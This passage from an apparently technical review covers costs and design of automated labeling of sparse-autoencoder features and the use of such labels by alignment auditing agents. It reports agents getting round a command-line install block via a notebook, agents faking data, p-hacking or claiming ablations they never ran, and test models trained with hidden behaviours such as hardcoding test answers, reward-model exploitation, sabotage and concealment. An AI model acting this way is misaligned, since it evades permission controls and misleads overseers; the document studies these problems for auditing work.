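The break-even rate ranges from 0.05% to 31%, mostly because of scoring. Running both full tests with Llama raises it about 15-fold, and switching from Llama to Claude raises it another ninefold. With labels from Llama and detection scores from Jev, it would return to about its 2024 level.

A designer can use the break-even rate to see where savings would matter most, but it isn't a target. If a system with lightly scored labels escalates 1% of its features, agents account for most of the cost, and a better flag or a shorter investigation would save the most money. At the same escalation rate, a system that scores everything with Claude spends far more on scoring.

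Scoring and agent investigations also draw on the same budget. Going from light scoring to both full tests with Llama adds about $12,000 per million features, which would pay for 7,000 to 31,000 investigations. That money would be better spent on agents unless the extra scores prevent a comparable number of wasted investigations.

### A budget for a million features

Suppose a team labels a million features with Llama 70B, runs both tests and escalates 1% of the features.

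| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Scan | Under $100 |
| Writing labels | $200 |
| Detection and fuzzing | $12,640 |
| 10,000 investigations | $3,900 to $17,000 |
| Total | About $17,000 to $30,000 |

If 38% of the labels are bad, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, the dictionary has 380,000 bad labels. The agents can repair at most 10,000 of them, or 2.6%, and only if every flag is right and every investigation succeeds. In the earlier example with noisy features, fewer than a quarter of the escalated features could get a better label. At that rate, the agents would repair about 0.6% of the bad labels. Investigating all 380,000 would cost between $148,000 and $646,000, even with perfect flags.

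Common faults therefore need a fix that uses fewer tokens per feature, so that it can run on every affected feature. In the audit, 14% of the labels were for output-centric features that Delphi had described by their inputs. At that rate, 140,000 features here would have this fault. TokenChange, a fixed method that lists the tokens a feature promotes, uses about 4,840 tokens per feature. Running it on all 140,000 would take as many tokens as running DAFI on about 900. The descriptions would be worse than DAFI's, but most of these features would otherwise get no output description.

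The case for escalating only a few features depends on good investigations being too expensive to run on every feature. FeatureExplainer with GPT-4o mini costs $0.0061 per feature, so it could investigate the whole dictionary for $6,100, less than half the cost of scoring it. But with that model, its refined labels showed no clear advantage over one-shot labels.

### Deciding on one feature

An investigation is worth its cost if

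p · r · V > a

where p is the chance that the label is wrong, r the chance that the agent repairs it, and V the value of the repair. V is itself the chance that somebody relies on the label multiplied by what the mistake would cost them.

Suppose p = 0.24, r = 0.5 and a wrong label would waste $100 of a researcher's time. If the researcher is certain to use the label, the expected benefit of an investigation is 0.24 × 0.5 × $100 = $12, well above its cost. If the chance that anyone will use the label is one in a thousand, the expected benefit is about one cent.

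There is a strong case for marking most doubtful labels as doubtful and investigating them only when somebody opens one or it turns up in a search. That person then has to wait minutes for the result. Investigating in advance makes sense when many people will use the label or when nobody will be there to wait, as in an automated audit.

The formula leaves out the chance that an agent makes a good label worse. If b is the chance of that, the condition becomes

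[p · r − (1 − p) · b] · V > a

The benefit in the example falls from $12 to about $8 when b = 0.05. Even a small b matters, because most of the labels in the queue may be fine. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes replaced a correct label in the middle of a run, so b isn't zero. A system can reduce b by keeping the old label unless the new one does better on fresh passages.

Checking p before starting the agent can also save money. A reliable detection score took an estimated 14 draws of passages on Pythia, which would cost about 8 cents per label at the Llama price, or about $8 for 100 flagged labels. If rescoring cleared 40 of them, it would save $16 to $68 in investigations.

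The term r is the hardest to estimate because DAFI's 80% pass rate comes from its own tests, and nobody has measured how often an agent's new label helps a person who uses it.

### Working without a scan

DAFI can find activating text without stored passages, using a tool that Liu and colleagues call short-context token probing. The tool places every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. The agent can then change the template and probe again.

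On 100 Gemma features, this approach reached an input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% when DAFI started from stored Neuronpedia passages. Its first hypotheses scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% with the stored passages, but refinement closed about two thirds of that gap.

Probing works well for features that respond to single tokens, but the "stop" feature would stay at zero on "The stop" and on nearly everything else in that template. A template beginning with "don't" would reveal it immediately, but the agent would need a reason to try that template.

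Probing one feature processed 0.59 million token positions, while a scan would have processed 4.72 million. If every feature needed its own 0.59 million, a scan would take less compute from about the ninth feature on. The crossover is probably later, because one initial pass over the vocabulary can cover every feature in the dictionary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the template in this test had two positions, so that pass accounts for about 0.51 million of the 0.59 million. The remaining 0.08 million would be specific to each feature, which puts the crossover at around 50 features.

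The financial saving is small either way. By the estimate used for the scan above, a model the size of Gemma-2-2B processes 4.72 million positions in about four minutes on one GPU. One DAFI investigation uses 758,000 tokens of a much larger model, which almost certainly costs more.

A hybrid system that labels every feature has already paid for its scan and has little reason to avoid using it. Probing is more useful when:

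- someone wants to study a few features in a new dictionary that has no stored passages;
- the model under study is so large that even one scan is expensive;
- a feature never fired during the scan, so there are no passages to start from.

Liu and colleagues also found a case where probing turned up activating tokens missing from the stored passages, so probing may be worth running even when such passages exist.

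### Time and parallel runs

In 2024, EleutherAI timed its pipeline with a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single workstation GPU. Writing a label took 3.1 seconds, and scoring it on five passages took 4.3 seconds. Writing a million labels one at a time would take 36 days, and running a 70-passage detection test on each would take nearly two years. A hundred GPUs working in parallel could do this work in about a hundredth of the time.

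With a commercial scorer, the provider's rate limit sets the maximum speed. Chen projects times and costs for eight parallel workers and a small test of 640 tokens per feature. For 425,984 features, equivalent to a 16,000-feature dictionary at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, detection would take 17 hours and cost $32. Simulation would take 156 hours and cost $794. Jev accepts 1,200 requests per minute, and about 23 workers would reach that limit, so adding more can't bring simulation below about 54 hours.

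Running a model locally removes the rate limit but can expose other bottlenecks. When Chen ran an 8-billion-parameter simulator on an H200 GPU, 11,590 passages took over two hours. The GPU was busy only 4.6% of the time because it was mostly waiting for the CPU to process probabilities, so more GPUs wouldn't have helped much.

Agents are harder to speed up because each experiment depends on the previous result. FeatureExplainer took 176 seconds per feature, compared with 7.4 seconds for a one-shot label. A full DAFI pass takes 8 to 10 minutes, according to Liu and colleagues' instructions to Claude Code. At DAFI's average of 2.9 rounds, a feature could take up to half an hour, although later rounds often repeat only some of the steps.

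Agents can still investigate different features in parallel. With 50 agents running at a time, 10,000 investigations would take about ten hours with FeatureExplainer and up to four days with DAFI. All 50 agents would need access to the model under study, so a system should batch their requests instead of loading 50 copies of it.

In DAFI, features that start together can't use each other's saved skills. Most of the benefit from skills came within the first 20 features, so a sensible compromise would be to run about 20 in sequence and then start the rest together. In the Qwen test, skills carried over from Gemma also reduced usage from 434,000 to 371,000 tokens per feature.

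Marin-Llobet and Ferrando claim a much larger saving over human work, writing that their system found in under two minutes what had taken a researcher about a day. But the researcher had worked out how a small circuit closes quotation marks in code, and the system recovered only two of the circuit's four key neurons. The comparison shows that a system can find candidate neurons quickly, but not that it can do the rest of the researcher's work.

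### Stopping limits

An agent without a limit can spend most of its budget on work that changes nothing, such as the 45 rewordings that Parkhamchuk and Payne observed. Late calls are also the most expensive if the agent re-sends its history each time. In the earlier example, stopping after 10 calls instead of 20 would cut the tokens read by nearly three quarters, from 630,000 to 165,000.

How a system enforces its token limit matters as much as the limit's size. Liu and colleagues based the restricted Claude Code agent's budget on DAFI's usage, but the agent used 3.1 million tokens per feature, about four times as many as DAFI. The system checked the budget only at the start of each round, so the agent could begin a round with few tokens left and then use far more. A system that needs a firm limit should count tokens after every call and reserve enough for the final label.

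Tight limits can hurt quality. The restricted version scored well below the unrestricted one on all three measures, so the extra tokens may have been useful. One option is to start every feature with a small budget and extend it only if the latest experiments have changed the substance of the hypothesis, not just its wording.

The decision rule also limits how much the agent should spend on each feature. If p · r · V is $2, the agent should never spend more than $2, even if it seems close to an answer. A feature that matters to an audit might justify $50. If the budget runs out before the agent finishes, the system should store the best-tested label so far and note that the investigation was incomplete.

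## Databases that people and agents can query

An agent can't check a label until it finds the feature and the evidence behind the label, so a hybrid system needs a database between the pipeline and the agent. Neuronpedia, Transluce and Goodfire have built such databases or tools that work with them. On Neuronpedia, the person or agent has to decide what to look up. Transluce's Monitor interface suggests which neurons matter, and Goodfire has let an agent choose for itself.

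### What a useful record holds

The table shows what an investigator needs from a record, with invented entries for the "stop" feature.

| Part of the record | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label, with the method and model that wrote it | Judging how far to trust the label | "the word 'stop'", from one call to a small model |
| Score, with the test and passages used | Deciding whether the label needs checking | 0.95 on detection, against random text |
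| Passages with their activations | Forming the first hypotheses | "we won't stop until morning" |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Spotting an effect that the label misses | No clear pattern |
| Model, layer and dictionary | Loading the right feature | Layer 20, feature 4,512 |
| A way to run new text and steer | Testing a hypothesis | "please stop the car" gives zero |

Real records have most of these parts. For example, one feature in Neuronpedia has three labels, all about monitoring or tracking, and the tokens it promotes most include "monitoring", "monitor" and "watch". The labels agree with one another and with the feature's effect on the output, so there is little reason to have an agent investigate it.

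Another Neuronpedia record is a better candidate for follow-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the feature "objective reporting", while o4-mini described word endings such as "-al" in Portuguese and similar languages. Unless the feature responds to both, at least one label is wrong. A program could find such pairs by comparing stored labels, which is close to the selection rule EleutherAI proposed in 2024. But this comparison would only work for features with two labels, and this feature has a second label because a user requested it.

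Some records have gaps that would slow an agent down. One feature from Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, has a label from GPT-4o mini but no scores. The monitoring record gives a firing rate of about 0.5% of tokens but lists no known activations, so an agent would have to write its own examples. The version of the labeling code can also be missing, as it was for the fuzzing runs that Chen studied.

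The number of stored passages for a feature also depends on how much text was scanned. The passages for another Llama Scope dictionary came from 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires once per million tokens would have about three passages. That dictionary was trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues found that shorter stretches left more features silent. An agent shouldn't assume that a feature with few stored passages is rare in ordinary use.

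### Neuronpedia as a service

Neuronpedia, created by Johnny Lin, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions. It has had a public programming interface (API) since March 2024, and according to Neuronpedia, all of the site's functions are also available through the API or its code libraries. Lin released the code and four terabytes of data in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025).

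Users can search by the meaning of a label or enter some text and see which features activate most on it. Searching by text can find features whose labels are wrong. A label search for "French" would miss the mislabeled French feature described earlier, but entering an informal French sentence might find it. The sentence would also activate features for its topic, grammar and punctuation, so somebody would still have to sort through the results.

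Han and colleagues took SAGE's starting passages and the baseline labels from Neuronpedia, and used the site's interface to measure activations on the sentences that SAGE wrote. DAFI also starts from Neuronpedia's passages by default. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne instead ran their own copy of the tools. They connected their agent to Delphi's stored activations and scoring code through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way of giving tools to a language model. A local server takes more work to set up, but the team controls the stored passages and the version of the scoring code.

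In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software it uses to read and change activations inside models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, expects people to use it through AI agents and suggests telling the agent to use the library. The engine provides the same 34 access points in every supported model, so an agent doesn't have to learn new names for each one. Lin also reports checking its output against other tools on more than 50 models.

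Lin reports that the engine achieves over 40 times the throughput of Transformers, a standard library for running language models, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a side-by-side demonstration on the same model, the engine finished about seven times faster. Throughput measures the work done across many requests, so the sevenfold figure is probably the better guide to how long a single agent waits for a result. Lin gives no evidence yet on whether agents reach better conclusions with the engine.

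A change to the labeling pipeline can fix some faults everywhere at once, without an agent. Existing methods gave generic labels such as "snippets of code" to features of a model trained only on Python, so Neuronpedia wrote a new explainer for Python code that produced more specific ones. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a labeling method that includes the tokens a feature promotes and is better at recognizing features that predict a particular next token.

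### Monitor and the 9.8 versus 9.11 mistake

The neurons in Transluce's database for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can take positive or negative values, so Choi and colleagues described each direction separately. One neuron responds to the Pacific Northwest in one direction and to phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra" in the other. The researchers searched a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text for the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They spent about $21,000 on writing and scoring the descriptions, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

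Monitor starts from a conversation instead of a search term. A user gives Llama a prompt, and Monitor ranks the active neurons by how strongly they fired or how much they contributed to a chosen part of the answer. The user can filter the list by the meaning of the neurons' descriptions. Monitor's AI linter groups related neurons, and the user can turn a whole group up or down and run the prompt again.

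In Transluce's best-known example, the user asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and Llama wrongly picks 9.11. The groups of active neurons include one about the September 11 attacks and one about Bible verses. This suggests that Llama is treating the numbers as dates or verses, in which case 9.11 comes after 9.8. When the user suppresses these neurons, Llama gives the right answer.

The correction shows that the suppressed neurons affected the answer, but not that Llama was representing biblical content. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content, and they suggest superposition might be the cause. The descriptions could also be too narrow, because they cover each neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues note that the neurons contributing most to an answer may be firing at lower levels.

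An agent could test this by running "version 9.11", "section 9.11" and "$9.11" through the model. If a supposed Bible neuron fires on all of them, a better label might be "numbers written in two parts". The explanation would then be that Llama orders decimals like chapter or version numbers, without involving the Bible. Suppressing the neurons would fix the answer under either explanation, so that result doesn't show which label is right. It would also help to suppress the same number of unrelated active neurons and to try other pairs of numbers, since a large enough change to the model might flip the answer for some other reason.

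A reader commenting on the Transluce founders' opening letter described a similar case. Llama answered that "berry" contained no r's, and Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is a single user's report, but it shows that someone outside Transluce could use Monitor to correct a wrong answer without labeling any neurons.

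The names of the groups need even more caution than the individual descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which used Transluce's descriptions to study moral reasoning, sets out how its clustering works:

1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's description.
2. An embedding model turns the short descriptions into vectors.
3. A clustering program merges groups while the average cosine distance between them stays below 0.6.
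4. GPT-4o-mini reads the descriptions in each group, writes a title and rates how similar they are from 1 to 7.

If cosine distance means one minus cosine similarity, as it usually does, groups can merge with an average similarity of just over 0.4, which is fairly loose. The title is also a summary of shortened summaries, and nobody tests it against the neurons' activations. A person who sees "September 11" in Monitor should open the group and read the passages before basing an explanation on it. Choi and colleagues also report that the linter sometimes fails to find informative groups, so the user may never notice an important neuron.

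Monitor's reliance on neurons now looks less dated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and use them to trace how a model produces an answer. If that holds up, a database of neurons could support the same investigations without the need to train an SAE. Transluce has published code for the descriptions and Monitor, so other groups can run the interface.

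### Goodfire's agents choose their own experiments

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an interface for exploring and steering SAE features in Llama 3 8B. In January 2025 it announced open SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to a notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had deprecated the demo interface and its API by February 2026. Neuronpedia still lists the Llama 3.3 70B SAE, but an agent built around Goodfire's API would have needed rewriting. A team that depends on another group's labels should keep its own copy of them, along with the weights needed to run new tests.

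Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes Scribe, an agent that writes and runs its own interpretability experiments. In an early test, researchers gave it example code, an SAE for the genomics model Evo 2 and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. Scribe returned several, including feature 2812, which fires on regions that code for ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in the Evo 2 preprint.

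This is encouraging because the researchers didn't tell Scribe which feature to look for, and because we can check its work against the published result it rediscovered. But it was one test run, and Goodfire doesn't say how many of the other features held up. Selection is also easier in genomics than for most language features, because biologists have already marked where genes and RNA regions are, while nobody has a similar map of where a model uses sarcasm.

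Goodfire found that agents work much better in a notebook, where they can load a model once and run short pieces of code against it. With ordinary scripts, a trivial error can force the agent to reload everything. The notebook also keeps the code, results and notes together, which makes the work easier to check. But when permission settings stopped agents from installing software through the command line, some realized they could install it through the notebook. This problem supports Parkhamchuk and Payne's choice of fixed tools, which restrict the experiments an agent can run but also limit what can go wrong.

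Scribe's failures are more serious for a label database. Goodfire says its agents lean toward optimism, and it describes three habits:

- **Shortcutting.** An agent that couldn't download a dataset might generate synthetic data and plot the trend it expected to see.
- **P-hacking.** An agent might call an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal", or emphasize the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
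- **"Eureka"-ing.** An agent might accept 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when the real cause was a bug.

All of these could produce a convincing label. An agent working on the "stop" feature could report only the sentences that fit its hypothesis, and a reader who saw no failed tests would have no reason to doubt the label. The summary of *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a related problem in which agents claim to have run ablation studies (removing a component to see what changes) when their code shows that they hadn't.

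Goodfire's remedies include a critic agent that reviews finished work, another agent that watches for shortcuts during the run, and a chat with a different model about the session. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, and Goodfire expects many of these problems to become less common as models improve. That seems likely for obvious shortcuts, but an agent that gets better at running experiments may also get better at making a weak result look strong.

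Goodfire has since started selling the research platform it built for itself. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 a month and describes one use that depends heavily on knowing what features mean. A researcher runs a fine-tuning dataset through a model, looks for concepts that the training was not meant to affect, and traces them to the examples responsible. A wrong label could lead the researcher to delete harmless data or keep harmful data.

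### Who chooses, and where the findings go

| System | Who chooses what to investigate | Where the findings go |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | The person or agent using it | New automatic labels, comments and lists can sit beside the original label |
| Monitor | A fixed ranking suggests neurons, and a person chooses among them | The user keeps the result, and Transluce describes no route back to individual labels |
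| Scribe | The agent, within a question set by a person | Notebooks with dates and titles, for people to review |

Neuronpedia comes closest to writing findings back to the database. One of its records has the label "religious texts" and a narrower label, which a user generated later, about references to Bible verses. Neuronpedia keeps both and lists the method and model that produced each. The second label may be better, but it also came from a standard labeling method, and its presence in the record doesn't mean that anyone tested it.

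Researchers can also add other kinds of results to Neuronpedia, and its setup guide covers generating and adding new feature data. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features that play a similar part in one of the model's answers, and Neuronpedia can save these groups and display them to its users. The groups describe how features act together on particular prompts and don't correct any feature's label.

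The agents that read from Neuronpedia mostly don't change its labels. SAGE narrowed a label about "n't" to "can't", but unless somebody adds the new label to the database, the next person to open that feature will see the old one and may repeat the investigation. Choi and colleagues used what they learned from Monitor to suggest improvements to their labeling method, such as scores that reward precision. Those changes could improve the next version of the database, but they don't fix a label that a user has just found to be wrong.

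As of October 2026, no published system seems to label a whole dictionary, flag doubtful labels, send an agent to investigate them and write the corrections back, with measured results for the full process. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando come nearest, with one loop that finds relevant features and another that refines their labels. They report results for the selected features and refined labels, but not for whether a shared database gets more accurate as agents work on it. A company may well have a complete system that it hasn't made public.

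### What write-back would need

The simplest safe rule is to add a new label without deleting the old one. For the "stop" feature, the database would store "'stop' directly after 'don't' or 'won't'" as the preferred label and keep "the word 'stop'" in the history. It would also store every test sentence, including those that contradicted the agent's hypothesis, and update the search index so people can find the feature under its new label.

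The system should check the agent's work before making the new label preferred. The FAR.AI talk presents MechEvalAgent, a framework that tests whether research followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. For a feature label, the system could rerun the stored sentences to catch invented activations. It could then have a different model write new sentences to test whether the label still predicts when the feature fires.

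Suppose an agent investigates 10,000 labels under the assumptions from the cost example. If 24% of the labels are wrong and the agent repairs half of those, it fixes 1,200. If it also spoils 5% of the 7,600 correct labels, it creates 380 new errors, nearly one for every three repairs. If a check blocks four fifths of the harmful changes and a tenth of the repairs, the database gets 1,080 repairs and 76 new errors.

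Human review becomes more urgent when agents write corrected labels back to a shared database automatically, because other people and agents will find those labels in searches, put them into groups and use them to decide what to study next. Goodfire argues that unreviewed experiments are less of a problem than unreviewed software because researchers can carry on with related work without relying on them, which is reasonable when the results stay in a notebook. If a label in a shared database is wrong, somebody has to find everything that relied on it, which is only possible if the database records who used which version.

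## Auditing agents that read feature labels

The systems described so far produce labels as their final output. An auditing agent has to find out what is wrong with a model, and it uses feature labels as one source of hints about where to look. A slightly wrong label does little harm if it points to the right subject, but even an accurate label is useless if the agent ignores it.

### AuditBench's models and scoring

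To measure how often audits succeed, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each model plays PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company, and has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, some models give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. Others hardcode the test answers when a programming problem is impossible and present the result as a complete solution.

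Four models share each behavior. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way. At first, the models trained on documents confessed to the behavior on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the post by Sheshadri and colleagues that accompanied the release. The researchers therefore trained every model to stop confessing, half with ordinary fine-tuning and half with KTO, a stricter method that also penalizes confessions.

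The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in most experiments it also gets one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A language model judges whether any of the ten is right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

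The scoring is generous because the agent gets ten guesses. An agent that sees a label about AI regulation can list "biased about AI regulation" without confirming anything, and it loses no points for the nine wrong guesses. Every target also has a planted fault, so the scores can't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

### How the SAE tool chooses which labels to show

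The SAE tool gives the agent a filtered list of feature labels. Sheshadri and colleagues produce the list as follows:

1. **Prompts.** They run the target model on 50 questions held out from the training against confession, such as "What are you not allowed to say?"
2. **Features.** They encode the activations at layer 50 with Goodfire's open SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. At each token they keep the 50 most active features, along with Goodfire's labels.
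3. **Syntax filter.** Claude Haiku 4.5 discards labels about punctuation, single words, code syntax or generic assistant behavior. Its instructions are to exclude a label when in doubt.
4. **Coherence filter.** Haiku rates from 0 to 1 how well the labels at each token fit a specific shared theme. The tool drops every token that scores below 0.4.

Some kind of filter is unavoidable. If a question and its system prompt come to about 40 tokens, the second step produces 50 × 40 × 50 = 100,000 labels, many of them repeats.

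The researchers tried eleven thresholds for the coherence filter on 12 of the 56 models. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens. They chose 0.4 because another language model, given the answer, most often rated the labels that survived at that threshold as strong evidence of the hidden behavior. They didn't run full audits at each threshold, since that would have been too expensive.

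The tool takes no input, which is probably its biggest weakness. The agent can't choose the questions, run a feature on a sentence of its own, or steer the model. If a label looks suspicious, the agent can't check it as SAGE or DAFI would, and can only question the model about it.

### How often the agent succeeded

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
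| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target model's text, not its internals. Text completion has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. These tools helped a great deal when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the responses, but none of them helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself.

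SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use the model's internals did better as a group, but only on some targets. On document models with ordinary training against confession, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for no extra tool. They made almost no difference on the matching conversation models and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on KTO models. The best of the five were activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words) and steering with a direction derived from confessions. Each beat the agent without extra tools on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

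The SAE tool's best reported case concerns a model that is skeptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 audits without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. After seeing labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

This is how a lead is supposed to work, but the example is hand-picked. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in roughly one model in 130, and this model was chosen from 56. It was also one of the 12 models used to set the coherence threshold. Because the labels were relevant, the gap is more likely to be a real effect than luck, but other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 audits, and two of the tools with generated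 prompts each did so in 15.

### Where the leads were lost

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by giving each tool's output to a language model and asking what it revealed. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents don't always use the tools they have. In two thirds of the audits that offered a plain text-completion tool, they never called it. A tool can also distract them. Agents that read Petri's transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without the transcripts, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but the number of audits in which it found a hidden concern for animal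 welfare fell from 60 to 37.

The third reason is that agents struggle to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool returned a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This label was a good lead and had survived both filters, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. It would have been better to give the model a problem that no program could solve without hardcoding the answers, along with a few test cases, and read the code it wrote.

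The filters may well have caused other failures. Several of the 14 behaviors concern how the assistant talks, such as growing more peppy as a conversation goes on. The syntax filter's instructions exclude generic assistant behavior, and the coherence filter's instructions exclude features about the assistant's communication style. If the SAE had a feature for escalating enthusiasm, the filters would probably remove it. They suit behaviors tied to a topic, which may be part of why AI regulation was the successful case.

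The questions also matter, because a feature has to fire before anyone can read its label. In the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, the relevant features are unlikely to activate when someone who hasn't claimed to work there asks about its hidden goals. None of the internal tools helped find that behavior. User sampling with generated prompts found it in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target model itself wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

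*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small forum study, used a public SAE on one of Anthropic's deceptive test models and found 43 features that separated replies hiding something from replies confessing it. The difference appeared when the researcher measured only the assistant's replies, but not when the features were averaged over the full conversation. AuditBench's tool seems to read features from the questions, not the replies. If the same pattern holds for AuditBench's models, the tool may be missing the most useful text.

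It also has no comparison model. Questions about secret agendas will activate secrecy features in almost any model, including the original Llama. Subtracting the original's activations, as in the model diffing described earlier, would remove most of this effect. An outside auditor might not have the original model, but a developer normally would.

Nobody has measured how accurate Goodfire's labels are on these targets, so bad labels could also explain some of the failures. One easy test would be to give the agent the list of labels from a different target. If it succeeded just as often, it wouldn't be getting anything from the labels. Another test would be to give it a short, hand-picked list of relevant labels. If it still failed, a better filter wouldn't help much.

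The result might differ with a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that well-designed tools may matter less as agents improve. The result is best read as evidence about one weak agent using one fixed list of labels.

### Anthropic's investigator and the hidden objective

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, gives a more favorable account of internal tools. It describes an investigator agent that can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A summary of the paper on DAIR.AI's academy site describes the interpretability tool as based on SAEs.

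The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users wouldn't like it. Reward models, which were used in its training, score a language model's answers and can have biases that the language model learns to exploit. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, researchers taught the model about 52 invented biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the other five without being shown how.

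Three of four human teams had already worked out the objective. The two teams with access to SAEs quickly found features related to reward-model bias, which led them to the objective.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent used its interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. As in AuditBench's regulation case, internal evidence first suggested a subject and ordinary questions then confirmed it. But recommending bottled water is presumably only a symptom, and to win, the agent still had to work out why the model did it.

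The auditing agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Anthropic reports that it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. A striking feature label could easily make this worse. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings in an outer loop raised the success rate to 42%.

That is a big improvement, but smaller than it might have been. Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13 and the outer loop always recognizes a correct answer. The chance of success with k runs is then

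1 − (1 − 0.13)ᵏ

which is already 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. If "many" means more than four, then the runs probably shared the same blind spots, or the outer loop sometimes passed over the right answer. Different starting leads for each run, such as different parts of the feature list, might make the runs more independent.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This doesn't flatly contradict AuditBench. The hidden-objective model had learned about the biases from synthetic documents, and AuditBench's internal tools also worked best on models trained that way. Unlike AuditBench's agent, Anthropic's could also search the training data. With only one target, a tool that happens to suit it will look essential. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested the agent on this same game, so even the 13% may be a little high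 for a new model.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has also used its agents on real models. The investigator and a second agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, both found notable behaviors in the company's models. The second agent's findings, including the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, went into the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety testing. The second agent works by talking to the model, so its findings don't tell us much about the value of feature labels.

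*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., January 2026) tested Anthropic's production audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. Including benign models fixes the gap in AuditBench's scoring, although two are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The saboteurs were not trained in concealment, so they were easier targets than AuditBench's models. The test measured the whole audit, including the person's work, so it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

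Planted faults may differ from accidental ones, and AuditBench also produced an accidental one. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behavior that nobody had planted. The scan showed that some target models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all of them from KTO models. The cause was a bug that put user messages in place of the assistant's replies in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The fault was so obvious in the transcripts that finding it hardly required examining the models' internals.

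### Finding a feature without any labels

The agent in AuditBench gets labels but can't test features, whereas agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) can test features without limit but never see a label. Each agent receives a concept, such as "Portuguese" or "tax filing", and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT.

The agent has only one tool, which takes up to 64 texts at a time. The tool either returns the features that fire most strongly on those texts or measures features that the agent names. Ten agents each worked through 20 tasks three times.

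The researchers scored each submitted feature on texts that the agents hadn't seen, alongside a reference feature for the same concept:

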